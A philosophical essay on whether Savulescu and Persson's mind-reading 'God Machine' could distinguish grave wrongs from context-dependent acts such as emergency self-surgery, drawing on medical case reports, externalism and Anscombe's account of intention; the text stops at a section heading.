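# Whether an all-knowing controller could judge emergency surgery and other acts that depend on context

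## The God Machine and the objection from context

The God Machine is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about a computer that reads every human mind and prevents people from doing anything gravely wrong, but leaves them free to do everything else. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) used it in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* to ask how much the freedom to do wrong is worth, and much of the later debate has also been about freedom.

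In 2014 the bioethicist John Harris raised another difficulty. To stop only gravely wrong acts, the machine has to identify them, but the same movement of a knife can be an attack in one place and an operation in another. Harris doubted that a computer could tell the difference by looking into people's minds, and he was not sure that God could either. The broader problem, for any controller, is how far the morality of an act depends on its circumstances, and whether somebody who knew all the circumstances would know what was right.

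### What the machine does

Vagena (2018) translated Savulescu and Persson's story into Greek in *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. The story is set in 2050, when scientists can alter the genes of human embryos so that each neuron emits a signal when it fires and responds to light of the same frequency. A worldwide network, the successor to the mobile phone network, collects the signals and sends them to computers trillions of times faster than any at the start of the millennium. The most powerful of these is the God Machine, which teaches and develops itself.

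The God Machine monitors the thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions of every human being. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016), a later reply to Harris, describes it more broadly as monitoring all of every person's mental states. On either description, the machine monitors only what is in people's minds.

The God Machine intervenes only against great harm, injustice and flagrantly immoral conduct, because its builders wanted people to have almost complete freedom. Nobody murders an innocent person any more, but people still tell small lies and cheat in small ways. The threshold for intervening is a certain amount of damage to the interests of a sentient being. Savulescu and Persson give examples but no measure of that amount. In 2016 they put murder, torture and rape above the threshold and petty theft below it. They set a threshold because they hold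 that interfering with somebody's freedom is bad in itself and that only preventing something worse can justify it.

The God Machine thought experiment leaves "grossly immoral" undefined. Garry Young (2020) points out in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* that the machine supposedly draws on an advanced science of morality, but readers never learn what that science has found. For brevity, Young counts an act as grossly immoral if most members of the society agree that it is. A machine that reads all minds could learn this standard directly from what people think. It would still have to work out whether a particular act falls under the standard, and the standard itself could be wrong, since majorities have approved of slavery.

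In the 2012 article, the machine intervenes only once a person has formed the intention to kill and it has become inevitable (in Vagena's Greek, inescapable) that he will act on it. In Persson and Savulescu's 2016 wording, the machine intervenes as soon as it registers that someone is about to decide on such an act, or immediately after the decision. Suppose a man resolves on Monday to poison his business partner on Friday. Under the 2012 wording, the machine leaves him alone for as long as he might still relent, which could be until Friday, whereas under the 2016 wording it acts on Monday, possibly before he has resolved on anything. Persson and Savulescu do not remark on the change and may not have intended it, but it affects Harris's objection because the earlier the machine acts, the more of the situation it has to predict.

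The person notices none of this. The machine alters his mental states within nanoseconds, and the would-be murderer "changes his mind" or, in the 2016 version, may forget about the whole thing. Young points out that people in the story know that the machine exists and what it is for, so such a man might later suspect that his second thoughts were not his own, but he could not check. Mistakes would therefore be hard to discover. A person whom the machine wrongly stopped would have no reason to protest and explain what he was doing, as he could to a police officer, because as far as he could tell he had changed his own mind.

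### Harris's objection

The God Machine came out of a dispute over moral enhancement, the attempt to make people morally better, in this case by drugs or other biomedical means. Savulescu and Persson had argued that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups and is inadequate for dealing with modern weapons or climate change, so research into such means is urgent. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, replied that the only reliable methods are upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking. He also drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost* to argue that doing right has value only if people are "free to fall". Savulescu and Persson use the God Machine to test that idea, since it prevents grave wrongs but never interferes with anyone who chooses well. They do not count it as moral enhancement, because it only blocks certain decisions and leaves people's motives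 unchanged. Whether a machine could identify grave wrongs is a separate question from whether the freedom to commit them is worth having.

In *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), Harris objected that context determines whether an act is a murder or a rescue, and that a machine that reads minds cannot access that context. His examples were a woman who performed a caesarean on herself and an amateur operating at the roadside, both of whom do things that would ordinarily count as terrible injuries. He added that perhaps not even God could access what is needed to judge such acts.

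Context here means the facts that bear on whether an act is right, other than the bodily movement and the agent's inner state. A man who breaks his neighbour's window is probably doing the right thing if gas is filling the house and the neighbour is asleep inside. If nothing is wrong in the house, he is damaging somebody's property. The gas is part of the context, but the man's belief that he smells gas is part of his inner state, and he could hold it just as firmly if there were no gas.

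Two years later, Harris (2016) argued in *Moral Blindness* that even a machine with godlike powers of thought might be unable to draw the distinctions that Savulescu and Persson need. His doubt is about the machine's thinking, whereas the 2014 objection was about its access to the facts. More information could therefore help to answer the earlier objection, but not Harris's.

### What "perfectly informed" could mean

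It is tempting to answer Harris by giving the machine more information until it is perfectly informed. That phrase is ambiguous, however, and the ambiguity decides what the objection has to prove. Call any outside agent that judges acts beforehand and can stop them a controller. The God Machine is a controller, and so would be a God who intervened. Controllers can then differ in what they know, and three grades of knowledge are worth separating:

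- A mind-reading controller knows every person's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. In the case of the broken window, it knows that the man believes he smells gas and wants to save his neighbour.
- A fact-knowing controller knows every non-moral fact, inside and outside minds. It also knows whether there is any gas, whether the neighbour is at home and whether the back door is unlocked.
- A fully omniscient controller knows every truth, including every moral truth there is. It knows all of the above and also whether the man ought to break the window, provided that there is a truth about that.

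Persson and Savulescu describe the God Machine as a controller that reads minds. They compare it with the Christian God to ask whether its complete knowledge of what goes on in people's minds violates a right to privacy. They do not claim that the machine knows everything else an omniscient God would know.

Two features of their description nevertheless make this somewhat harder to maintain. First, the threshold concerns damage to a victim's interests, and often nobody knows how badly an act will damage someone. The machine reads the minds of victims and bystanders as well as the agent's, but if nobody knows that the gun is loaded, mind-reading won't reveal it. Second, Persson and Savulescu say in a 2016 aside that we may also imagine the machine preventing grossly immoral acts that people would commit unintentionally. A nurse who picks up the wrong syringe, for example, intends to help,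 and nothing in her thoughts shows that the injection is deadly. To stop her, the machine would have to know what is in the syringe, and unless a colleague happens to know, that takes a fact-knowing controller.

The force of Harris's objection depends on what the controller knows. He can say that a mind-reading controller lacks some of the relevant facts, which is the most natural reading of the point about context. A fact-knowing controller, by definition, knows every non-moral fact, so he would have to claim either that those facts don't settle the moral question or that the controller might know them all and still fail to draw the right conclusion, as his 2016 remark about powers of thought suggests. A fully omniscient controller would also know any truth about whether the man ought to break the window, so it could lack an answer only if there were no such truth. "Perhaps not even God"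 is therefore a modest claim if God can only read minds, but an extremely strong one if God is omniscient, as most theologians believe.

### Reasons, verdicts and differences

Even if the controller has the facts, it still has to reach a verdict from them, and philosophers use two terms that help describe how. A pro tanto reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act and that other considerations can outweigh. If you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, the promise is a pro tanto reason to go. An all-things-considered judgement is the verdict on an act after weighing every relevant reason. If your daughter has a high fever on Saturday morning and nobody else can look after her, you conclude that, all things considered, you should stay at home. The promise still counts, which is why you ought to ring your friend and apologise.

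Harris describes morality as basically a matter of choosing what is for the best all things considered. Persson and Savulescu, on the other side of the dispute, agree that acting well takes sound judgement about this, along with the motivation to act on it. The controller therefore needs more than a list of pro tanto reasons, which other reasons can outweigh. There is a weighty reason not to cut someone open, for example, but surgery is often justified.

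The remaining term is supervenience, the thesis that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. If two drivers stop in front of the school gate and only one does wrong, their situations must differ in some other way, such as the time of day or the presence of an injured child in the back seat. Most moral philosophers accept the thesis, including many who disagree about most other questions.

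Supervenience allows a more exact statement of what Harris needs. Write *N* for the complete non-moral description of a situation, *P* for the part of it that describes what is in people's minds, and *M* for the moral status of the act. Supervenience then says that for any two acts *a* and *b*:

if *N(a)* = *N(b)*, then *M(a)* = *M(b)*.

It does not follow that if *P(a)* = *P(b)*, then *M(a)* = *M(b)*. Harris's point about context amounts to the claim that this second conditional is false, because two acts can match in everything mental and still differ morally. A mind-reading controller would fail on such a pair, since it receives the same input both times and so has to treat the two acts alike. A fact-knowing controller could not fail in this way, because any moral difference between two acts would come with some difference in the facts it knows.

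*P* covers everybody's mind, not just the agent's, so a counterexample must also hold fixed what the victim, the neighbours and the gas engineer think. It is not enough for two people to have the same thoughts while holding a knife. Supervenience guarantees only that a moral difference comes with some other difference. It does not identify which differences matter or establish the verdict in either case.

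### Three questions about any controller

A defence of the God Machine has to show that the controller can know the facts that bear on an act, that those facts determine a verdict, and that a verdict of grave wrongness permits the controller to stop the act. None of these claims follows from the one before it. Harris's objection, as he stated it in 2014, mainly concerns the first claim, though his mention of God brings it closer to the second.

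Whether to stop the act is a separate question from both. Most people would agree that a son who means to humiliate his dying father is about to do something very wrong, but many of them would still not want anyone to intervene in his brain to change his mind. Savulescu and Persson defend intervention on the ground that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom, in a passage from the 2012 article quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments on both sides. Robert Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects that the machine dominates people even while it leaves them alone, as a kindly master still dominates a slave. His objection would hold even if all the machine's verdicts were correct.

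The weighing argument is more vulnerable to Harris's objection. It weighs a small loss of freedom against a victim's life, so it depends on the machine having correctly identified an act with a victim. If the machine mistakes a rescue for an assault, the person it stops loses some freedom and the person who needed rescuing may die.

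## Emergency surgery on oneself and on a stranger

Harris took the first of his two examples from a BBC story of 7 April 2004, "Woman gives herself a caesarean", which he cites in *How Narrow the Strait!* The news agency UPI (2004) carried the story the same day and traced it to a report in a medical journal. Doctors have described a number of comparable cases, including some in which a similar wound resulted from a very different act. These cases can be used to check how the acts differed and whether a machine that reads minds would have noticed the difference.

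### A caesarean without a doctor

The patient in the medical report was a forty-year-old woman from a Mexican village. *Self-inflicted cesarean section with maternal and fetal survival* (Molina Sosa, Galván Espinosa and colleagues, 2004) does not name her, but she is generally known as Inés Ramírez Pérez. Her operation is usually dated to 2000, although the Southeast Missourian reported that Rafael Valle, one of the paper's four authors, put it about two years before publication.

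Discover's *Case report* (2016) reprints the doctors' account at length. The village had no running water, electricity or sanitation, and the nearest hospital was eight hours away by car. A local nurse provided some health care, but none during pregnancy. Two years earlier, Ramírez Pérez had lost a baby in the womb because of obstructed labour, in which the baby cannot pass through the birth canal. Now she was in labour at term and again could not deliver. Rather than lose another baby, the doctors write, she drank some spirits and opened her own abdomen with a kitchen knife, relying on what she knew from slaughtering animals.

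The boy breathed and cried at once. Before she lost consciousness, his mother sent one of her other children for the nurse, who closed the wound. Hospital surgeons repaired the damage many hours later and had to operate again after a week. Both mother and child survived.

Discover comments that she had no other choice, which is probably fair but a little strong. She might have sent for the nurse first, or set out for the hospital and hoped that the baby would survive the journey. The doctors do not record how long she had been in labour, what state the baby was in or whether anybody had a car, all of which affect how reasonable her decision looks. They are more interested in why she had to make it, and they conclude that it would not have happened with access to care during pregnancy and delivery.

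A camera on the wall would have recorded a woman inflicting a terrible injury on herself and endangering her baby. Her act was a rescue because the labour was obstructed, help was too far away and she was trying to save the child. The first two are facts about the world outside her mind, but as far as anyone can tell, she believed both correctly. A machine that read her mind would therefore have understood her situation roughly correctly. To show that such a machine could misjudge an act, Harris needs a second woman who has the same thoughts in different circumstances.

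### The same operation for other reasons

Molina Sosa and colleagues searched the internet for a similar case and found none. Szabó and Brockington (2014), in *Auto-Caesarean section*, went through the medical literature and found 22. In 19 of these they had enough information to assess the circumstances and the probable motive:

- Eight women were in the agony of obstructed labour and took matters into their own hands.
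- Seven apparently intended to kill the child.
- Four acted because of some form of mental illness.

The cases run from 1785 to 2012 and come mostly from Eastern Europe, Russia and the United States, according to *Auto-Caesarean Section*, the MGH Center for Women's Mental Health's summary of the review. Most of the women who wanted to end the pregnancy were unmarried or having an affair. The summary attributes the majority of cases to prolonged or obstructed labour, but that group, though the largest, has only eight of the 19 cases. Szabó and Brockington suspect it would be larger if more reports came from Africa and South Asia, where many women give birth without modern obstetrics. The numbers include only cases that doctors happened to see and thought worth publishing over more than two centuries, so they are not rates.

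The God Machine monitors intentions, so it could distinguish a woman who wants to save her baby from one who wants to be rid of it, even though the same operation is a rescue in one case and an attempt to kill in the other. The review therefore supports Harris less than it first appears to. The reviewers had to infer motives from other doctors' reports, some of them very old, and could not classify three of the women at all. A mind-reading controller would not have this difficulty, and would probably separate the eight from the seven better than any doctor could.

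The controller would also find differences among the eight women. The MGH Center for Women's Mental Health points out that the pain of obstructed labour can cause rage and even suicidal feelings. Some of these women may have wanted above all to end the labour, with little thought for the child. The controller could detect this, but would then have to decide how much the motive matters when the baby has to come out either way.

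One of the four women with a mental illness is a harder case for the controller. She had already given birth vaginally, would not acknowledge it, and then operated on herself. She may have known the truth and denied it. But if she sincerely believed that the baby was still inside her, her thoughts could have been much like those of a woman in real need, and the important difference was that her womb no longer held a baby. A controller that reads all minds might learn of the birth from somebody who had seen it. If she had been alone, it would have to rely on her own thoughts during the birth.

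*Farther Account of the Case of a Negro Woman* (1786) concerns an enslaved woman in Jamaica who performed a caesarean on herself one night in 1769. An earlier account reported that she died on the eleventh day. David Morton, the physician who treated her, corrected this. Her wound healed within five weeks and she later gave birth to a living child, although the baby she delivered that night died of tetanus on the fifth day. UPI's statement that the Mexican operation was believed to be the first successful one is right only if success requires the baby to survive too. The anonymous writer describes the blade, the wound and the treatment but gives no motive. The woman may have been in obstructed labour, or she may not have wanted to bear a child into slavery. Morton examined the wound within about three hours, but his description of it favours neither explanation.

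### A wound first reported as an assault

Judging an act in which one person wounds another depends on the victim's state of mind as well as the agent's. In *Uterine Penetrating Wounds in Pregnant Women*, Dolińska-Kaczmarek, Burchardt and colleagues (2025) recount a case that E. P. Sakala published in 1989. An eighteen-year-old American who was 24 weeks pregnant came to an emergency department with stab wounds in her abdomen. She and her partner claimed that somebody had assaulted her. An investigation established that her partner had stabbed her, with her consent, to end the pregnancy. She had tried to do it herself but could not. The fetus died, and she recovered fully.

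Dolińska-Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe a 29-year-old woman whose husband stabbed her several times in the last third of her pregnancy to harm the fetus. She and her daughter both survived. In both cases a man used a knife on his pregnant partner and aimed at the fetus. Apart from the outcome, the largest difference is that the first woman had agreed to it, whereas the second, as far as the description shows, was the victim of an attack.

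An observer who knew only the man's mind could get this wrong, because a man may believe that his partner consents when she does not. The God Machine reads her mind too, so it does not depend on his impression. The couple's story about an assailant would not have deceived it either, whereas human investigators had to find out the truth.

Her consent means that the partner did not act against her will, but it does not make what he did right. He still endangered her life, and the fetus died. Someone who believes a fetus at 24 weeks has a right to life will judge his act very differently from someone who thinks the woman's wishes are decisive, even if they agree about everything that happened.

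Other cases in the same review involved no wrongdoer. A woman in Cameroon slipped and fell on the knife she was carrying, and a seventeen-year-old in Russia fell on a kitchen knife. The wounds passed through the uterus and injured the fetus, just as in several of the attacks. In Australia, a woman wounded herself while drinking heavily, and doctors discovered that she was 25 weeks pregnant only when they examined her. The fetus did not survive. If the woman had not known about the pregnancy either, nobody knew that her act threatened anyone but herself, so a mind-reading controller could not have found out.

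In March 2018, a man broke into his former partner's house in a Polish village at night. Two people died and four were injured, including a woman in the 37th week of pregnancy whom he had stabbed repeatedly. Dolińska-Kaczmarek and colleagues treated her, and her emergency operation began within an hour of the attack, 23 minutes after she reached the hospital. Surgeons opened her abdomen, which the attacker had already pierced twice, to deliver the baby and treat her injuries. She went home three days later. The baby died of pneumonia in his seventh month, and the autopsy did not establish a direct link to his injuries. The attacker and the surgeons both cut into the same woman, but a controller that could read their intentions would have told them apart.

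### An appendix in Antarctica

In some cases motive and consent are not in doubt, and the judgment depends entirely on the situation. Leonid Rogozov was a 27-year-old surgeon from Leningrad and the only doctor among the twelve people who spent the winter of 1961 at Novolazarevskaya, a new Soviet base in Antarctica. *Auto-appendectomy in the Antarctic* (Rogozov and Bermel, 2009), an article in the BMJ, a British medical journal, draws on his reports and diary and on the diary of the station's director, Vladislav Gerbovich. The lead author is Leonid Rogozov's son, so the tone should be treated with some caution, but the diary entries date from the illness and the days after it.

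On 29 April, Rogozov noticed symptoms that he recognised as appendicitis. At first he told no one, since nobody could help and he did not want to frighten his friends. Antibiotics and cooling failed to stop the illness, and by the next day his temperature had risen and he was vomiting more often. The ship would not return for a year, and snowstorms made flying impossible. He saw only one way out, which was to operate on himself, and he wrote that this was "almost impossible".

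Rogozov told his colleagues how to prepare the room and what each should do. A meteorologist passed him the instruments, a mechanic held a mirror and adjusted the lamp, and Gerbovich stood by in case one of them felt sick. Rogozov also showed them what to do if he lost consciousness. He removed his own appendix in an hour and three quarters and was back at work within two weeks.

Rogozov wrote in his diary that the appendix would have burst within another day, but LITFL's *Leonid Rogozov*, a later biographical page on a medical education site, reports that it had already perforated. When he decided to operate, nobody could have known which was true, because nobody could see the appendix.

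Rogozov's isolation makes his decision easy to defend. Rogozov and Bermel mention an earlier surgeon, a Dr Kane, who operated on his own appendix in 1921 and whose assistants completed the operation. Assistants who could complete it could presumably have performed all of it, so Kane had an alternative that Rogozov lacked. Kane may have had good reasons for operating on himself, but he does not seem to have needed to.

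Rogozov also needed Moscow's approval for the operation, which the commander of the base had to get, according to The Daily Star's *The man who cut out his own appendix*. Rogozov and Bermel write that contact with the outside world was no longer possible, but if both accounts are right, Rogozov and Bermel must mean physical contact. Officials in Moscow were in something like the position of a controller, because they had to judge the act beforehand and could forbid it, but they could not read minds or examine the patient. They may also have had to consider the Soviet Union's reputation. Rogozov's son explains that a failed operation would have brought bad publicity to the Antarctic programme.

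Rogozov's case is an imperfect test of the God Machine because he operated on himself, and the grave wrongs that Persson and Savulescu give as examples are all things that people do to others. It is unclear whether the machine would intervene when a competent adult risks his own life. Ramírez Pérez's caesarean is a better test because a mistake could also have killed her child.

### A stranger at the roadside

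Harris's amateur surgeon operates on somebody else. Harris doesn't name the operation in 2014 or in his 2016 reply. The obvious candidate is a tracheotomy, which opens a blocked windpipe through the neck so that air can reach the lungs.

Suppose a motorist finds a passenger unconscious at the scene of a crash. The passenger cannot breathe, and the motorist has tried and failed to clear the throat. He is not a doctor, but he knows roughly what a tracheotomy involves, so he starts to cut into the passenger's throat with a penknife. This would look like an attack to anyone driving past.

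Whether he should do it depends first of all on the passenger's chances. Write *p* for the probability that the passenger survives if the motorist operates, and *q* for the probability that the passenger survives if he waits. Leaving aside injuries short of death, operating improves the passenger's prospects only if

*p* > *q*.

An amateur may well fail, so let *p* be only 0.2 (the figures are invented). If the windpipe is completely blocked and the nearest ambulance is forty minutes away, *q* is close to zero, so operating raises the passenger's chance of survival by almost 0.2. If an ambulance is two minutes away, *q* might be 0.7, and operating reduces the passenger's chance of survival by 0.5. If the windpipe is clear and the passenger has only fainted, *q* is close to 1, and the operation is a disaster. The motorist's skill, good intention and hand movements can be identical in all three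 situations.

A general success rate for amateurs would therefore not tell us whether this motorist should try. A low rate is a strong reason to wait when help is near, but hardly any reason when the passenger will otherwise suffocate. The motorist's own chance of success may also be far from the average, since he might be a vet, or his hands might be shaking too badly to hold the knife.

Consent is less straightforward here than in the earlier cases, because the passenger is unconscious. People normally presume that someone in this position would agree to a rescue, as does the law in many countries. That presumption would be false if the passenger were terminally ill and had decided long ago to refuse any operation to keep him alive. His refusal is a fact about his mind, but he is not thinking about it while he is unconscious. In Savulescu and Persson's story, the computers receive signals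 from neurons when the neurons fire, so the God Machine might not detect the refusal at that moment. It would need to have stored the decision when the passenger made it, or to find it in the memory of his wife or his doctor. If he carries a card in his wallet stating the refusal, there is also physical evidence of it, though the motorist is unlikely to look for a card before operating.

Finally, the motorist might recognise the passenger as an old enemy and see that the crash gives him an excuse to use a knife. If he knows that the windpipe is blocked, he might save the man's life by accident while trying to kill him.

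### Pairs that differ in one fact

Changing one fact without changing others is harder than it looks. If the passenger's windpipe is clear, the motorist will normally see his chest rise and fall, so the motorist's beliefs will differ too.

When the two cases in a pair below differ in a physical fact, the agent therefore has the same beliefs and intentions in both. When they differ in a fact about someone else's mind, the agent's own mind and the physical surroundings are as similar as possible.

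| Fact that differs | First case | Second case | Where the fact lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the airway is blocked | The passenger's windpipe is blocked, and the motorist opens it. | The windpipe is clear, but the motorist honestly believes that it is blocked. | The physical world, inside the passenger's body |
| Whether labour is obstructed | A woman far from any hospital cannot deliver and operates on herself to save the baby. | The baby would have arrived within the hour, but she believes that it is stuck. | The physical world, inside her body |
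| How near help is | The nearest ambulance is hours away, as the motorist believes. | An ambulance is parked round the corner, but the motorist believes that it is hours away. | The physical world, though the ambulance crew also know where they are |
| Whether a conscious patient consents | The patient understands what the motorist proposes and nods in agreement. | The patient means to refuse, but the motorist takes a jerk of the head for a nod. | Another mind, the patient's |
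| Whether presumed consent is correct | The unconscious passenger would want the operation, as the motorist presumes. | The passenger decided years ago to refuse it, and the motorist has no way of knowing. | Another mind, and perhaps a card in the passenger's wallet |
| What the agent intends | The motorist cuts in order to let the passenger breathe. | The motorist makes the same cut in order to kill him. | The agent's mind |

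## What reading a mind leaves out

In a part of *How Narrow the Strait!* headed "Context Is (Almost) All", Harris argues that a machine which reads minds could not tell such cases apart. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The God Machine identifies grave wrongs by reading people's minds.
2. Brain states, motives and intentions do not settle whether an act is a murder or a rape, because context matters too.
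3. If the contents of minds do not settle a question, nobody can answer it by reading minds.
4. Therefore, the God Machine cannot tell whether an act is a murder or a rape.

The conclusion depends on step 3, which Harris seems to take for granted, but step 3 is false. You could learn whether your wrist is broken by reading the radiologist's mind after she had looked at the X-ray, but whether it is broken depends on the bone, not on anything in her mind.

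Step 3 would be true if it claimed only that reading minds cannot reveal a fact that has left no trace in any mind. But it would then support only the weaker conclusion that the God Machine will fail when the decisive fact has left no such trace.

Rape is a poor example for Harris's purposes. The main fact that the God Machine can't learn from the attacker's mind is whether the victim consents, and it can read that in the victim's mind. Under English law, it also matters whether the man reasonably believed that she consented, but much of that depends on what he saw and heard, which the machine could read too. Age is an exception because it is not a mental state, but the machine could usually read it in the mind of somebody who knows it.

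Murder gives Harris more to work with, because the decisive fact may be a physical one that nobody knows.

### Grief, genes and whom we mean

Harris supports step 2 with three examples. In one, a friend claims to feel grief although nobody has died. However upset the friend is, it seems wrong to call this grief, seemingly because of what has happened rather than what the friend feels.

I doubt the example shows that much, since people also grieve over losses that never happened. If the police wrongly tell a mother that her son has drowned, she grieves, even though he is on his way home. Her grief requires only that she believes she has lost him, and a machine could read that belief. If Harris's friend has no such belief, the machine would detect that too.

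Another example comes from genetics. A gene that helps to form a fly's eye in a fly will help to form a mouse's eye if biologists put it into a mouse. (In the best-known experiment, in 1995, biologists in Basel did the reverse and put the mouse version of the gene into flies, which grew extra fly eyes.) What the gene produces depends on the animal around it, and similarly, the same state of mind might be part of a murder in one setting and a rescue in another. But biologists who know which animal the gene is in can predict which kind of eye will grow. So although the analogy is a good reason to think that a controller needs to know the context, it gives no reason to doubt that the controller could know it.

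The remaining example, the only one of the three that mentions God, comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein wrote that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Harris gives the remark in his own rewording of Elizabeth Anscombe's translation.

Sorgiovanni (2019), in *Wittgensteinian content-externalism*, explains the reasoning behind such remarks. Suppose you know two Smiths, and when someone tells you that Smith is coming tonight, you take this to mean one of them. What makes it a thought about him is more likely to be that you had just been discussing him, or that you would name him if asked, than that a picture of him came into your mind. You could have understood the words without any picture, and a picture would not have been enough anyway, because it could be interpreted in more than one way, just as a drawing of an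 arrow points to the right only if you read arrows in the usual way.

Hilary Putnam discusses a similar example in *Wittgenstein on Reference and Relativism*, one of his Gifford Lectures. Wittgenstein asked what makes a thought a thought of his brother in America. Whom an ordinary picture shows depends partly on how people use it, so they would never think it could only be of one person. But they are tempted to imagine the thought as a super-picture that could not be of anyone else.

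On this reading, Wittgenstein means that God could find out whom you were speaking of by listening to the conversation, but not by inspecting what was in your mind at that moment. The God Machine can do something similar, because it was already reading both speakers' minds when the conversation began. It can probably also work out whom you would name if somebody asked, since Persson and Savulescu describe it as predicting people's decisions.

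Wittgenstein's followers might reply that the earlier thoughts also get their content from their surroundings, so reading more minds for longer only postpones the problem. Whether they are right depends on how far things outside the thinker determine the content of a thought.

### Thoughts that depend on their surroundings

Externalism about mental content is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates this dependence with mosquito bites. A surgeon could make a mark on your skin exactly like a mosquito bite, but it would not be one, because no mosquito bit you. Externalists hold that many thoughts depend on outside facts in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*,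 these include intentions as well as beliefs.

Putnam gave the most famous argument. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from H2O. Putnam argued that people on Earth still referred to H2O when they said "water", while their doubles referred to XYZ. Other philosophers extended his argument from words to thoughts. If a woman on Earth believes that water quenches thirst, her double on Twin Earth has a different belief, which is about XYZ, even though their brains are in the same state (ignoring the water in them).

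Tyler Burge argued that what a person believes also depends on how other people use language. Jane has a pain in her thigh and believes that it is arthritis. She is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. A second Jane has exactly the same history and brain, but grew up among people who use the word "arthritis" for a wider group of illnesses that can affect the thigh. Burge holds that she has a true belief about that wider group, not a false belief about arthritis.

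Many philosophers are not convinced. Tim Crane replies that Jane is disposed to do the same things in both situations, so she has the same concept in both and merely uses the wrong word for it on Earth. Jerry Fodor accepts that the two Janes' beliefs differ in one sense, but holds that they also share a narrower kind of content that doesn't depend on the environment. In a 2009 survey of philosophers reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism and 20 per cent chose the opposing view. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, rejects Burge's way of using Twin Earth but thinks that a different argument from the same story succeeds.

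If externalism is true, the intention behind cutting a throat could depend partly on the surgeon's surroundings. Suppose the motorist at the roadside has a double on Twin Earth, where people breathe a gas indistinguishable from air. The motorist intends to let air into his passenger's lungs, and his double intends to let in the other gas. Their intentions differ although their brains do not, but this makes no moral difference because each is trying to save somebody's life.

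Thoughts about particular people are more promising for Harris. Suppose two patients on a ward are called Smith, and one has agreed to an operation on his throat while the other has refused. A surgeon picks up a scalpel and thinks, "Smith agreed to this." His brain at that moment might be in the same state whichever Smith he means. If he means the one who refused, he is about to operate on a man without his consent. Which Smith he means depends on things like whom he spoke to yesterday and whose notes he has read.

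Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates an exact copy of part of England that lasts two minutes. A man in this copy does just what an English mathematician does when calculating, and Wittgenstein asks whether we ought to say that he is calculating. A surgeon in the copy would raise the same doubt. He holds the scalpel correctly, but nobody trained him, his patient was never ill before, and neither of them will exist after the two minutes are up. I am not sure whether this is an operation, and a complete record of both brains would not help much to decide it.

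Externalism only partly supports Harris, however. If externalism is true and the God Machine has only the signals from people's neurons, it may be unable to work out what they are thinking. But Savulescu and Persson stipulate that it can. If it knows that the surgeon means the Smith who agreed, it must know enough about the surgeon's surroundings to tell which Smith that is. The more a thought depends on its context, the more of that context anyone who knows the thought must know. Externalism may therefore be a reason to doubt that such a machine could exist, but a machine that did what Savulescu and Persson describe would know more about the world than "mind-reading" suggests.

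Externalism also concerns a different part of the context from the one Harris needs in the surgery cases. To believe that this passenger's windpipe is blocked, the motorist may need to have had some contact with windpipes, or with people who talk about them. But he has the same belief whether it is true or false, so even perfect knowledge of its content would not show whether the windpipe is blocked.

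### One cut under many descriptions

Anscombe's short book on what makes an action intentional, *Intention* (1957), suits Harris's purpose better. In it she pointed out that the same action can have many descriptions, and that the agent may know some of them and not others. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* gives her example of a man who is sawing a plank. He knows that he is sawing a plank, but he may not know that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but if he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's, he does it intentionally only under the first description.

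The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that Oedipus intentionally struck a man on the road and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down. He is pumping water into a house's supply, and because the water is poisoned, he is also poisoning the people who live there. If he is doing all this on purpose, each description gives the intention behind the one before. He moves his arm in order to pump, and he pumps in order to fill the tank. Philosophy Talk's *Philosopher of Action* adds that the people in the house are Nazis, which may change the minds of readers who had begun to think of the man as a villain.

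The motorist's cut has a series of descriptions too. He moves the knife to open the windpipe, and he opens the windpipe so that the passenger can breathe. A murderer could move a knife in the same way to make his victim bleed to death. A mind-reading controller can tell these two series apart. But other descriptions may be true of the motorist's act without him knowing. He may be cutting open a windpipe that was never blocked, or operating on a man who has refused all operations.

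This suggests a better version of step 2. A controller can learn from reading the agent's mind which descriptions his act is intentional under, but not always which other descriptions of the act are true. It may need to know both to judge whether the act is right.

An agent's beliefs matter as well as his intentions. Anscombe considers a version of the pumping man who knows the water is poisoned but doesn't care, because he is only doing his job. He is not pumping in order to poison anyone, so a machine that searched only for murderous intentions would miss him. The God Machine also monitors beliefs, so it would detect that he expects people to die.

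Anscombe's account raises another problem for the God Machine, because she denies that an intention is something extra that accompanies an action and makes it intentional. She also complains that philosophers look for a man's intentions only in his mind and consider what he actually does last, when they should consider it first. If she is right, there may be no single event in the motorist's brain that the machine could identify as his intention to save the passenger. In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young raises a related doubt about whether the machine is even intelligible, given how philosophers usually understand the relations between belief, desire, intention and action.

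Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, is not persuaded by Anscombe's complaint. We usually find out what people intend by watching what they do, but that doesn't mean their intentions depend on what they do. Physicists find out about electrons from blips on a measuring device, and nobody thinks that electrons depend on the blips. Speaks suggests that Anscombe may have meant only that we cannot explain what an intention is without first explaining intentional action. His criticism is close to the objection to Harris's step 3, because what an intention or a murder depends on is a separate question from how somebody could find out about it.

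Anscombe also supplies a test that a controller could use. Someone who does one thing to bring about another cannot keep that intention once he accepts that the first won't lead to the second. Suppose the motorist learned that his cut would not let in any air. He would stop or try something else if he was trying to rescue the passenger, but might carry on if he wanted the passenger dead. A machine that can predict decisions could apply this test without asking anybody or locating an intention in the brain.

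### What everybody knows between them

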